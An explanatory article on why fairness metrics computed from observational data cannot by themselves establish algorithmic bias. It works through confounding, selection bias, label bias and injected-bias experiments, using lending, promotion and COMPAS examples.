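# Detecting algorithmic bias as causal inference from observational data: confounding, selection and what cannot be measured

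## What a fairness metric measures and why the question behind it is causal

Algorithmic bias is a systematic disadvantage that a computer system imposes on members of one group relative to another. These systems are mostly statistical models that predict something about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend. Researchers and regulators usually look for bias by using existing records to compare how often the model approves members of each group, or how often it errs about them. These records are observational data, meaning that they don't come from an experiment. The groups may differ in income, schooling or much else, some people may be missing from the records, and the recorded outcomes may be wrong. Trying to establish causes from such data is called causal inference.

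In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office set out its allegations against Earnest Operations, a student lender that uses algorithmic models to decide who gets a loan and on what terms. One input was the average loan default rate associated with an applicant's school. The office alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. Earnest agreed to stop using the variable.

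In a simpler version of the case, an auditor has only a lender's files and finds that the model approves one group less often than another. To call that bias, the auditor would have to know whether the groups differ in their ability to repay, and if so why. The auditor would also need to know whether the files cover everyone who applied and whether "default" means the same thing for every borrower. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) lists discrimination, prior disadvantage, measurement error, unequal opportunity and legitimate qualification as possible sources of such a gap, alone or in combination. The auditor cannot tell from the gap alone which of these produced it.

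An audit of this kind involves four quantities. The protected attribute, A, is a trait, such as race or sex, for which the law forbids unequal treatment or the auditor suspects it. The prediction, Ŷ, is the model's output, here 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The recorded label, Y, is the outcome recorded in the files, here 1 for repayment and 0 for default. The true outcome is whether the borrower actually repaid. The files do not contain it, so the standard metrics use Y in its place, and the formulas below have no symbol for it.

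### Four metrics on one table

A fairness metric is a number that compares a system's predictions or errors between groups. The invented figures below cover 100 applicants from each of two groups. They include the repayment behaviour of refused applicants, which no real lender has.

| | Group a, repay | Group a, default | Group b, repay | Group b, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
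| Refused | 12 | 28 | 16 | 54 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The base rate, meaning the share of a group with a positive outcome, is 60% in group a and 40% in group b.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The model approves 60% of group a and 30% of group b, so it fails by 30 percentage points. Some auditors instead take the ratio, here 0.5, and compare it with the 0.8 threshold used in US employment practice, known as the 80 percent rule. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to requiring equal approval rates. A lender could meet the requirement by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the rates matched. And a model that predicted every repayment correctly would violate it whenever the groups' repayment rates differ.

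They proposed two criteria that take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires that people who repay have the same chance of approval in each group, or in other words that the true positive rates match:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

The rates are 48 out of 60, or 80%, and 24 out of 40, or 60%. Equalized odds is stricter. It requires equal opportunity and also equal false positive rates, which here means that people who default have the same chance of approval:

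P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

Those rates are 12 out of 40, or 30%, and 6 out of 60, or 10%. The model fails both criteria.

Predictive parity turns the condition round and starts from the people whom the model approved:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

In group a, 48 of the 60 approved applicants repay, and in group b, 24 of the 30 do. This share, called the positive predictive value, is 80% in both groups, so the model passes.

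The same 200 decisions thus pass one test and fail three, and the conflict is not an accident of these figures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that ties the quantities together. With p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, it reads:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

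For group a this comes to 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.3, and for group b to 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.1, as in the table. If a model makes some false approvals and has the same predictive value in two groups with different base rates, its true positive rate and false positive rate cannot both be equal across the groups.

Chouldechova derived this to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. (Here the "positive" outcome, reoffending, is the bad one.) ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, answered that the score satisfied predictive parity. In ProPublica's data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended, so at any cutoff where predictive parity held, the two groups' error rates had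 to differ in some way.

Even models that predict as well as their inputs allow will generally perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ, as Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect real inequalities between groups. How to interpret a gap therefore depends on why the groups differ, and none of the four formulas includes that information.

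### The causal question

Someone who calls the lender biased usually means that it refused people because of their group. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019) made this explicit in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* by replacing the question of whether a decision is discriminatory with whether the protected attribute has a causal effect on it.

A US federal appeals court put the matter in similar terms in 1996, in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*. According to the opinion as FindLaw reproduces it, the central question in an employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Other appeals courts need not adopt this wording. The *Carson* court imagined an employer that keeps black workers who rank in the top quarter of its staff and white workers who rank in the top half. A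 black worker at the 60th percentile would lose a job that a white worker with the same rank would keep. The example is clear because the court stipulated the employer's rule, whereas an auditor who has only decisions and outcomes must infer it.

Statisticians express the question through potential outcomes, the results one person would have under each of several alternatives. Ŷ(a) is the decision an applicant would receive as a member of group a, and Ŷ(b) is the decision the same applicant would receive as a member of group b. Under one of Khademi and colleagues' definitions, a decision rule is fair if the average of Ŷ(a) − Ŷ(b) over the whole population is zero. In hiring, their example, a company's files record its decision about a woman who applied, but not the decision it would have made had she been a man. One of the two decisions is missing for every applicant. Demographic parity compares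 the recorded decisions for women with those for men, which would give the causal answer if people had been assigned to groups at random, but in general it does not.

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which. For a student lender, one might draw arrows from race to the school a person attends, from school to loan approval, and from race directly to approval. School is then a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another, because race influences where people study and the school's default rate influences the loan decision.

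Marital status, another characteristic protected by US lending law, illustrates a different causal structure, confounding. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them move together without one causing the other. Here the confounder is age. Older applicants are more often married and tend to have longer credit histories, so a lender that ignores marital status may still approve married people more often.

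Arrows from two variables can also meet at a third that both cause, called a collider. Looking only at cases with one value of the collider can create a false association between its causes. If a lender approves only applicants with a high income or a long credit history, all its low-earning borrowers have long histories, even if income and history are unrelated among applicants.

Whether age, school or approval is a confounder, a mediator or a collider depends on how the data were generated. The spreadsheet doesn't record this, so the auditor has to know it from another source.

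A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind at hand, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. If a lender sets interest rates by lottery, its records identify the effect of the rate on default. But files that leave out age do not identify the effect of marriage on approval without further assumptions, however many files there are. To identify their causal measures, Khademi and colleagues must assume, among other things, that each kind of applicant has some chance of appearing in either group. They must also assume ignorability, which means that among people alike on the measured variables, group membership is unrelated to how each person would be treated as a member of either group. They acknowledge that observational data alone can neither verify nor contradict ignorability.

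### Metrics on data nobody randomised

*Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld and Mammo, 2018) connects fairness metrics to observational causal inference. People use a metric to learn whether a model discriminates, which amounts to asking whether an attribute such as sex causes a different result. But they compute it on data where nothing was randomly assigned and sex is correlated with other attributes. The known problems of observational studies, such as omitted variables, should therefore make the metrics fail too. Hinnefeld and Mammo used causal inference only as a framework for judging six existing metrics, which they tested on data with known bias added. They did not apply its methods to detect bias.

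Some uses of a metric don't fit their description. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on the standard criteria, defends comparing error rates because this draws attention to who is harmed by a model's mistakes. In the table above, 40% of the group b applicants who would repay don't get a loan, compared with 20% in group a. That is a burden whatever its origin, and reporting it requires no causal claim. Causal claims become necessary when someone wants to say who is responsible for the gap or what would close it.

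Hinnefeld and Mammo classify the bias in a dataset by its cause. Selection bias, which they call sample bias, occurs when entry into the data depends on group, outcome or their causes. Their example is a dataset of graduate applicants, in which gender influences which department a person applies to and some departments admit far fewer people than others. Label bias occurs when the recorded label departs from the true outcome differently for different groups. In a causal graph, it appears as an arrow from the protected attribute to the recorded label that bypasses the true outcome. Their example is that US schools suspend or expel Black and Latinx children more often than white children for similar behaviour, so a dataset that uses suspensions to measure misbehaviour has label bias.

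Missing records and wrong labels can each change a metric while the lender's conduct stays the same. Suppose that half of the group b applicants who repay are missing from the records, regardless of what the model decided about them. That leaves 12 approved repayers, 8 refused repayers and the same 60 defaulters. The group's approval rate falls from 30% to 22.5% and its predictive value from 80% to 67%, while its true and false positive rates stay the same. Suppose instead that the records include everyone but list a quarter of the group's repayers as defaulters, again regardless of the decision. The approval rate stays at 30% and the true positive rate at 60%, but the predictive value falls to 60% and the false positive rate rises from 10% to 17%. In both cases, an auditor would find that approved members of group b repay less often than approved members of group a, and might conclude that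 the lender was lenient towards group b.

Deleting the protected attribute from the model's inputs removes the direct arrow from the attribute to the decision in the causal graph but leaves the paths through other variables in place. Even the direct arrow may in effect remain, because the other inputs are often enough to reconstruct the attribute. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history, where a visit to any one website is only weakly related to gender but visits to many sites together predict it well. If the attribute helped to predict the recorded label, a model trained without it will use the same information from the other inputs, which computer scientists call redundant encodings.

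Mortgage lenders once deliberately used zip codes as a proxy for race, a practice known as redlining. Hinnefeld and Mammo point out that the same thing can happen unintentionally when developers train a model on data with label bias. In the Earnest case, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that a variable describing schools led to a racial disparity.

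## Why the same data can come from a fair or an unfair process

In the lending example, missing records and wrong labels changed the metrics while the lender's conduct stayed the same. Conversely, organisations that treat people very differently can produce identical records, and every metric an auditor computes from those records will also be identical.

### Three processes behind one table

Suppose a company uses a model to choose workers for promotion. The model predicts whether a manager will rate each worker's performance as good or poor, and the company recommends everyone with a predicted rating of good. An auditor receives these invented records, in which the model has predicted every rating correctly:

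| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Rated good, recommended | 500 | 300 |
| Rated good, not recommended | 0 | 0 |
| Rated poor, recommended | 0 | 0 |
| Rated poor, not recommended | 500 | 700 |

The model passes equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity because it makes no errors in either group. It fails demographic parity because it recommends 50% of group a and 30% of group b. At least three processes could have produced this table.

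In process 1, the ratings are accurate and the records are complete. Half of group a and 30% of group b do good work, and the model finds everyone who does.

In process 2, 500 of the 1,000 workers in group b do good work, but managers rated 200 of those 500 as poor. The model predicts these ratings, so it does not select those 200 people. It selects 60% of the good workers in group b and all of the good workers in group a.

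In process 3, group b has 1,400 workers, of whom 700 do good work. One branch never sent in its ratings, and the 400 members of group b there all do good work. The model uses other information to score all 400 correctly. It therefore recommends 700 of the 1,400, or 50%, the same share as in group a.

| | 1. Accurate records | 2. Wrong ratings | 3. Missing workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rates, computed from the records | 0 | 0 | 0 |
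| Actual gap in true positive rates | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gap in selection rates, computed from the records | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gap in selection rates among all workers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The right response depends on which process produced the data. Suppose the company raises the number of recommendations in group b's records from 300 to 500. If the records are accurate, it will promote 200 people who do poor work. If managers misrated 200 people, it could undo the harm, but only by picking those 200 out of the 700 with poor ratings, and the table doesn't show who they are. If 400 good workers are missing, it will recommend 900 of the 1,400 people in group b, or 64%, against 50% of group a. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, proved a general version of this last result. When selection bias has affected one group and not the other, even a perfectly fair model will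 generally show a gap in the records, so forcing that gap to zero makes the model less fair.

Accurate and complete records don't make process 1 fair, either. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank that uses one model to approve loans and another to set interest rates. Higher rates make default more likely, so if the bank overcharges one group, it creates a real difference in default rates, which then seems to justify lending to that group less often. The company could likewise create a real difference between the groups by giving group b worse training.

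### Two lenders with the same scores

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the label, the protected attribute and the prediction, meaning how often each combination of the three occurs. With two groups, two labels and two predictions, there are eight combinations, all listed in the first table above. An auditor can calculate any of the four metrics from those eight numbers, so processes that produce the same numbers get the same verdict.

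Even when every label is correct and nobody is missing, the same data can come from a fair or an unfair process. Hardt and colleagues constructed a pair of scenarios that show this. In both, A = 1 denotes group a and A = −1 denotes group b, with equal numbers in each, while Y = 1 denotes repayment and Y = −1 denotes default.

The first lender profiles its applicants. Repayment depends on group:

P(Y = y | A = a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2ay))

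So 88% of group a and 12% of group b repay. The lender also sees each applicant's financial record, X, which equals Y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The score that best predicts repayment is R = A + X. Two applicants with the same financial record therefore get scores two points apart if they belong to different groups.

The other lender looks only at income, Z. Incomes differ between the groups, but repayment depends on income alone:

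P(Y = y | Z = z) = 1/(1 + e^(−2yz))

The best score is simply R = Z, and two applicants with the same income get the same score whatever their group.

Within each group, scores have the same distribution at both lenders. At the profiling lender, group a's repayers score 2 on average (1 for their group and 1 for repaying) and its defaulters score 0. For group b the averages are 0 and −2. Hardt and colleagues gave the income lender's applicants the same mixture of incomes. In group a, 88% of incomes come from a bell curve centred on 2 and 12% from one centred on 0. In group b, 12% come from a bell curve centred on 0 and 88% from one centred on −2.

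People with a given score are also equally likely to repay at both lenders. At the profiling lender, the odds of repayment are e^(2A) before anyone looks at the financial record, and the record multiplies them by e^(2X), giving e^(2(A + X)), or e^(2R). At the income lender, the odds are e^(2Z), which is also e^(2R). Group, score and repayment therefore have the same joint distribution at both lenders, so no oblivious criterion can tell the lenders apart. Both scores fail equalized odds, but at each lender people with the same score are equally likely to repay whatever their group.

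The standard repair is also the same calculation in both cases. Hardt and colleagues show that the best score satisfying equalized odds is R − A. Subtracting A removes the profiling lender's adjustment for group and leaves the financial record, but at the income lender it gives people with equal incomes different scores because of their group.

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues redrew this pair as causal graphs and extended the result to criteria that also use the model's input features. In their approach, the auditor first names the resolving variables, which the protected attribute influences in a way the auditor accepts as non-discriminatory. Income might be one. A score shows unresolved discrimination if some path of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the score without passing through a resolving variable. Kilbertus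 and colleagues proved that no criterion based on the joint distribution alone can in general determine whether such a path exists, even for the best possible predictor.

The qualifier "in general" is needed because of an assumption called faithfulness, which researchers often make when they infer causal graphs from data. Under this assumption, when two variables are unrelated, either overall or among people alike on a third variable, the reason is the layout of the arrows and not an exact balance of numbers. If faithfulness held, the two lenders could not produce the same data. Among people with the same score, group and repayment are unrelated at both lenders. The arrows guarantee this at the income lender, but at the profiling lender it happens only because the score gives group membership exactly the weight that best predicts repayment. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such a balance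 arises naturally when people design predictors. This is plausible, because once a score makes full use of group membership, knowing a person's group adds nothing to the prediction. Assuming faithfulness would not help with the promotion records anyway, because they don't include the true quality of the work.

Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that people should argue less about which fairness criterion is right and more about what they are willing to assume about how the data arose. But *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) warns that methods which trace label bias along causal paths are very sensitive to the assumed causal graph, which in most cases nobody can verify empirically. Drawing the graph at least makes the assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them.

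### Choosing a metric requires knowing the bias

If managers misrated good workers, the auditor should use selection rates, which don't depend on the ratings, and ignore the true positive rates, which wrongly suggest the process is fair. If good workers are missing from the data, the true positive rates are right and the selection rates wrongly suggest bias. So the auditor has to know what is wrong with the data before choosing a metric, but wanted the metric to find that out. Hinnefeld and Mammo call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

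Favier and colleagues describe a typical workflow in which a practitioner picks a metric, minimises it and declares the model fair. According to *Fairness On The Ground*, papers on fairness metrics commonly acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows how far this can mislead. The researchers scored segmentation models, which mark out a region of an image, by how well that region overlapped with the labelled one. They had both clean and deliberately corrupted labels, so they could compute each gap between groups twice. When they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the gap measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. At the same level of corruption, labelled regions that were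 too large made the measured gap too big (8.3 points against a true 1.7), and regions that were too small made it too small, so someone with only the corrupted labels could not have known which way to correct it.

Medical imaging has realistic examples of the same ambiguity. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes one dataset in which a disease is more common among patients of one race because of unequal access to healthcare, and another in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less well in some languages. Either could leave one group with a different share of positive labels, as in processes 1 and 2. An earlier paper, *No Fair Lunch* (2023), gives paired examples of this kind and calls the causal structures in each pair "indistinguishable from observational data alone". It adds that a difference in how common a disease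 is may not be unfair.

These situations are common. Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 benchmark datasets that researchers use to test fairness methods, each tied to a concrete decision such as lending or university admission. They looked for labels that only stand in for the outcome of interest, selection bias, and policies like the bank's interest rates, and found at least one of these problems in every dataset. They report the label problem in 69% of the datasets, selection bias in 85% and all three problems in about 60%.

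Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalized odds, say that neither satisfying nor violating it proves whether a model is fair. They recommend using the measure to find concerns that people who know the domain should investigate.

### Facts from outside the records

What the auditor of the promotion model needs is a fact that differs between the three processes. Here are three candidates:

| | 1. Accurate records | 2. Wrong ratings | 3. Missing workers |
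|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all group b workers who do good work | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Number of group b workers on the payroll | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Share of group b's poor ratings that are wrong | 0% | 29% | 0% |

The top row is a known base rate, which the company might get by giving a skills test to a random sample of its whole workforce. The company can learn the sampling rule, meaning how people got into the file, from its payroll. The bottom row requires a validated label, which comes from having independent assessors re-rate some of the workers whom managers rated as poor. Any two of these facts are enough to identify which of the three processes produced the data. Real records may have both wrong ratings and missing people, in which case the company can't tell from a base rate alone how much each contributes.

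A small amount of outside evidence can be enough. If 200 of group b's 700 poor ratings are wrong and assessors re-rate 20 of the 700 at random, the chance that they find no mistakes is about 0.1%. The auditor would learn more about process 2 from a few days of re-rating than from any analysis of the original file.

Assuming a base rate is much weaker than measuring one. Some auditors assume that both groups are equally good, so any recorded difference must be an artefact. Favier and colleagues proved that selection bias can always explain a recorded difference between groups with equal base rates, provided that entry into the data depends only on group and true outcome. In the promotion records, 50% of ratings are good in group a and 30% in group b. The missing branch accounts for this difference, with a true rate of 50% in both groups. But if group b's records were complete and about 670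 poor performers were missing from group a, the true rate would be 30% in both, so an auditor who assumes equal rates still has to decide which group's records are incomplete.

In hiring, outside evidence can reveal a disparity that the usual metrics miss. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual metrics then indicated parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from an audit study. In audit studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a sign of group membership. Because the researchers write the applications, they know that the candidates are equally qualified, which they couldn't determine from ordinary hiring records.

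Companies can also create the outside fact themselves. Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, propose randomised experiments, in which chance decides who receives a treatment such as an advertisement. Because the company knows exactly how it assigned the treatment, it can estimate the effect on each group without first drawing a full causal graph, which they consider infeasible for large industrial systems. They acknowledge that experiments are costly to set up, and that in high-stakes areas such as medicine, experiments can only switch at random between already vetted algorithms.

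### Would more data or more features be enough?

Collecting more records of the same kind reduces only sampling error. If the company had a million workers in each group, rated by the same process, the shares in the table would stay the same and all three explanations would still fit them. Fawkes (2025), in *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that selection bias is almost always present where people apply fairness methods, and that it makes most causal effects impossible to identify from observational data alone.

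More features can help, within limits. Favier and colleagues illustrate this with an invented dataset of 100 candidates, here rearranged to give the share with a positive label:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's degree | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

If we didn't know people's degrees, men and women could be equally qualified overall, and label bias could explain the whole difference in their labels. The degrees rule this out if label errors depend only on a person's sex and true outcome. No man with a bachelor's degree has a positive label and every man with a doctorate has one, so the men's labels contain no errors (unless they are completely reversed) and the men's true rate is 71%. Among women with doctorates, two-thirds have positive labels,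 so at most a third of all women who deserved a positive label can have wrongly received a negative one. The women's true rate is therefore at most 41%.

Another possible explanation is that men and women with the same degree are equally qualified, but a third of the women who deserved a positive label didn't get it. The women's rate of positive labels would then be two-thirds of the men's at every level of education, as it is in the table.

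The degree column ruled out one explanation only under the assumption that errors don't vary with education. If the evaluators were harsher on women without doctorates, men and women could again be equally qualified overall. Favier and colleagues say that this assumption may not hold in the real world. They add that even when an explanation passes the test, many different error rates remain compatible with the data, and choosing among them requires prior information. Results from an independent skills test would be more useful than another column from the candidates' CVs, if the auditor had reason to believe the test worked equally well for men and women.

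## Testing fairness metrics on data with known bias added

An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a dataset can't tell which metric to trust on it. Researchers can still study how the metrics behave by taking a dataset, treating its records as true, and adding a bias of known type and size, for example by changing some labels or deleting some people's records. They then train a model on the altered data and see which fairness metrics change.

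Researchers who add bias to data also have to choose which records to test the model on. Metrics computed on records with the added bias show what an auditor would see, since an auditor has no clean copy, while metrics computed on clean records show how the model actually treats people. Hinnefeld, Cooman, Mammo and Deese (2018) used biased test records. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) used clean ones, and *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2026) used both. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement between the three studies.

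### Four versions of one dataset

Hinnefeld and colleagues began with a client's private dataset of 129,993 US citizens, each with a score from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services. A cutoff of 0.5 produced positive labels for 1,296 of the 10,653 Black citizens (12%) and 64,536 of the 119,340 white citizens (54%).

To add label bias, they lowered the cutoff for a positive label to 0.3 for white citizens and raised it to 0.7 for Black citizens. If a white and a Black citizen both scored 0.6, only the white citizen got a positive label. To add selection bias, they kept every Black citizen but kept each white citizen with a probability of 0.8 if the citizen's score was at least 0.5 and 0.2 if it was lower. In the versions without selection bias, they kept each citizen with a probability of 0.5. This gave four versions of the data: clean, label bias only, selection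 bias only, and both.

Favier and colleagues show that if entry into the data depends only on group and true label, selection multiplies each group's odds of a positive label by a constant. For white citizens the constant here is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The selection bias therefore raises their odds from 1.18 to 4.71 and their positive rate from 54% to 82%, while the rate for Black citizens stays the same.

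Hinnefeld and colleagues ran the whole procedure on two base datasets. For Experiment A they kept only the white citizens and assigned each of them a race at random, which made the base rates equal. For Experiment B they used the original data, with rates of 12% and 54%. In each case they split every version into training and test records and fitted an elastic net logistic model, a form of logistic regression that shrinks the weights of less useful variables. They then computed six metrics:

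| Metric | What it compares between Black and white citizens |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | Average prediction |
| Difference in residuals | Average of prediction minus label |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rates |
| Equal mis-opportunity | False positive rates |
| Disparate impact | Positive prediction rates, as a ratio |
| Normalised mutual information | How much a person's prediction reveals about their race |

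With equal base rates, the metrics worked fairly well. All six indicated the least bias in the clean version, and all except the difference in residuals indicated the most in the version with both label bias and selection bias. Most were about equally sensitive to the two, but the difference in residuals was more sensitive to label bias, and equal mis-opportunity was more sensitive to selection bias.

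With unequal base rates, all six metrics indicated significant bias even in the clean version, which had no added bias. Five of them were still lowest on that version, and the exception was again the difference in residuals. Most metrics changed more under selection bias than under label bias, and label bias alone hardly changed them. An auditor would have got nearly the same readings whether or not the agency had used a much stricter cutoff for Black citizens. This may be partly because only 12% of Black citizens had a positive label to begin with, so the stricter cutoff could lower their rate by at most 12 percentage points.

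### How far the guidelines hold

Hinnefeld and colleagues advise auditors to start by considering what the true base rates should be. If legal or moral considerations require equal rates, they think most metrics are straightforward to apply. If the true rates differ, they advise auditors to consider how people collected and labelled the data. Where selection bias is likely, they suggest normalised mutual information, which responded well to it in Experiment B. When base rates are unequal, they consider disparate impact particularly unsuitable and label bias extremely hard to detect. Above all, they recommend using human judgement to interpret every metric unless an outside source establishes the truth.

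That last recommendation is well supported, but the more specific ones have less support. A legal or moral requirement of equal rates is not evidence that the true rates are equal. If they differ, the auditor is interpreting the metrics as if the conditions of Experiment A applied, when those of Experiment B do.

The two experiments differ in more than their base rates. Assigning race at random made the groups about equal in size, whereas Black citizens were 8% of the original data. It also broke every link between race and the other variables, so the model in Experiment A must have had race as an input, because no other input could have distinguished the groups. Any of these differences might help explain why label bias showed up in one experiment and barely in the other.

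The strong reaction to selection bias also comes partly from the test records rather than the model. Suppose a model in Experiment A predicts every true label correctly. In the population, it gives a positive prediction to 54% of each group. In test records with the added selection bias, it gives one to 54% of Black citizens and 82% of white citizens, a gap of 28 points, although its prediction for each person is unchanged. Normalised mutual information would also reflect this gap. That helps someone checking whether the sample is distorted, but it could lead an auditor to blame a fair model.

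Nobody else can rerun the experiment, because contracts prevented Hinnefeld and colleagues from naming the client or sharing the data. They tried one model family and one strength of each bias, and their case for normalised mutual information rests on a single dataset. The "true" score was the output of an earlier model, as they point out, so it may have contained bias from the start. They reply that their conclusions apply wherever the truth has similar imbalances, which is reasonable for base rates. But a model's score is probably easier for another model to predict than whether people actually sign up, so the error rates might be different with real outcomes.

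### Missing people, wrong labels and proxies

Ceccon and colleagues used five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets, all public. One dataset had two protected attributes, so they tested eight combinations of dataset and attribute. They either deleted a random share of the disadvantaged group's training records or changed a share of its positive training labels to negative, and left the test records unchanged. They ran each setting ten times. They excluded the protected attribute from the model's inputs and measured the strength of its proxies by how well a classifier could predict it from the other variables, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

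The table gives the gap in true positive rates for six of the eight combinations. Base rates are for the advantaged group first.

| Dataset and attribute | Base rates | No added bias | 80% of group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes), gender | 31%, 11% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 45%, 7% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
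| Crime (US communities), race | 73%, 18% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), gender | 41%, 40% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS, race | 61%, 48% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables (US employment), race | 57%, 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group did not change the gap by a statistically significant amount in any of the eight combinations. Removing the whole group changed it significantly in three, and in one of those the gap narrowed. Flipping just 20% of the group's positive labels significantly widened the gap in four.

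Label bias widened the gap between groups most when the other variables were strong proxies for group membership. If those variables reveal a person's group, the wrong labels lower predictions only for the mislabelled group. Otherwise, they lower everyone's predictions somewhat and the gap grows less, as happened with Folktables. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies from the Adult data one at a time, label bias had less and less effect on the gap. Jones and Glocker found a similar pattern in medical images after mislabelling 25% of one group's positive cases. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods for removing bias on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and found that proxy strength helped to predict the results of all seven.

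When Ceccon and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap in six of the eight combinations. They conclude that adding more records with bad labels can harm the people it is meant to help. The evidence is weak, because the improvement was larger than its standard deviation only for marital status (0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06). They also warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

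Their figures support the main finding of Hinnefeld and colleagues about unequal base rates. With no bias added, the largest gaps were in the two combinations whose base rates differed most, at 0.36 and 0.33, and the smallest was for the X-rays, where the rates were nearly equal. But the test records with no added bias were simply a random sample of the original dataset, whose labels may already have had problems. Legast and colleagues avoided some of these datasets because other researchers had seriously criticised them.

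Ceccon and colleagues also proposed a Data Bias Profile, a set of measures that an auditor can compute without clean records. One measures how much less well a model separates positive from negative cases in the disadvantaged group. It rose in nearly every dataset as they flipped more labels, though barely in COMPAS. A high reading in the records alone doesn't establish label bias, because separation would also be worse if the group's outcomes were harder to predict for some other reason, such as short credit histories. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data in which the groups differ. They also give no threshold for when a reading is too high.

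### The same models on clean and biased test records

Legast and colleagues looked for datasets with little initial difference between the groups, so that they could more plausibly treat the records as true. They used data on 649 students taking a Portuguese course, a rebalanced subset of 532 of those students, and two Open University courses with 7,040 and 7,632 students. The task was to predict who passed. Boys and men were the disadvantaged group, with a pass rate at most 5.7 percentage points below that of girls and women.

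They added label bias by changing the grade and then deciding again who had passed:

biased grade = grade − β × A × scale + noise

Here A is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, β sets the strength of the bias, and the scale is half the difference between the lowest and highest grades. If grades run from 0 to 20, a β of 0.2 takes two points off each boy's grade before the noise is added.

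The study modelled three kinds of selection bias. Random selection removes members of the disadvantaged group by chance. Self-selection mostly removes those with low grades, as when only well-qualified women apply for a job in a male-dominated field. Malicious selection removes disadvantaged people who passed and advantaged people who failed. The study tested three types of model, trained at many strengths of bias with and without eight methods for reducing it, on both clean and biased versions of the same records.

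Label bias in the test records distorted accuracy and equalized odds, but not demographic parity, which doesn't use the label. Selection bias distorted all five measures tested, but its largest distortion was smaller than the largest from label bias. Self-selection made the gap in selection rates look smaller than it was, and malicious selection made it look larger.

Demographic parity correctly measures the gap in a model's decisions even when the labels are wrong, but it doesn't show whether label bias caused the gap. In Experiment A by Hinnefeld and colleagues, the difference in means rose because the model had learned the biased labels and treated the groups differently. In Experiment B, a large gap already existed.

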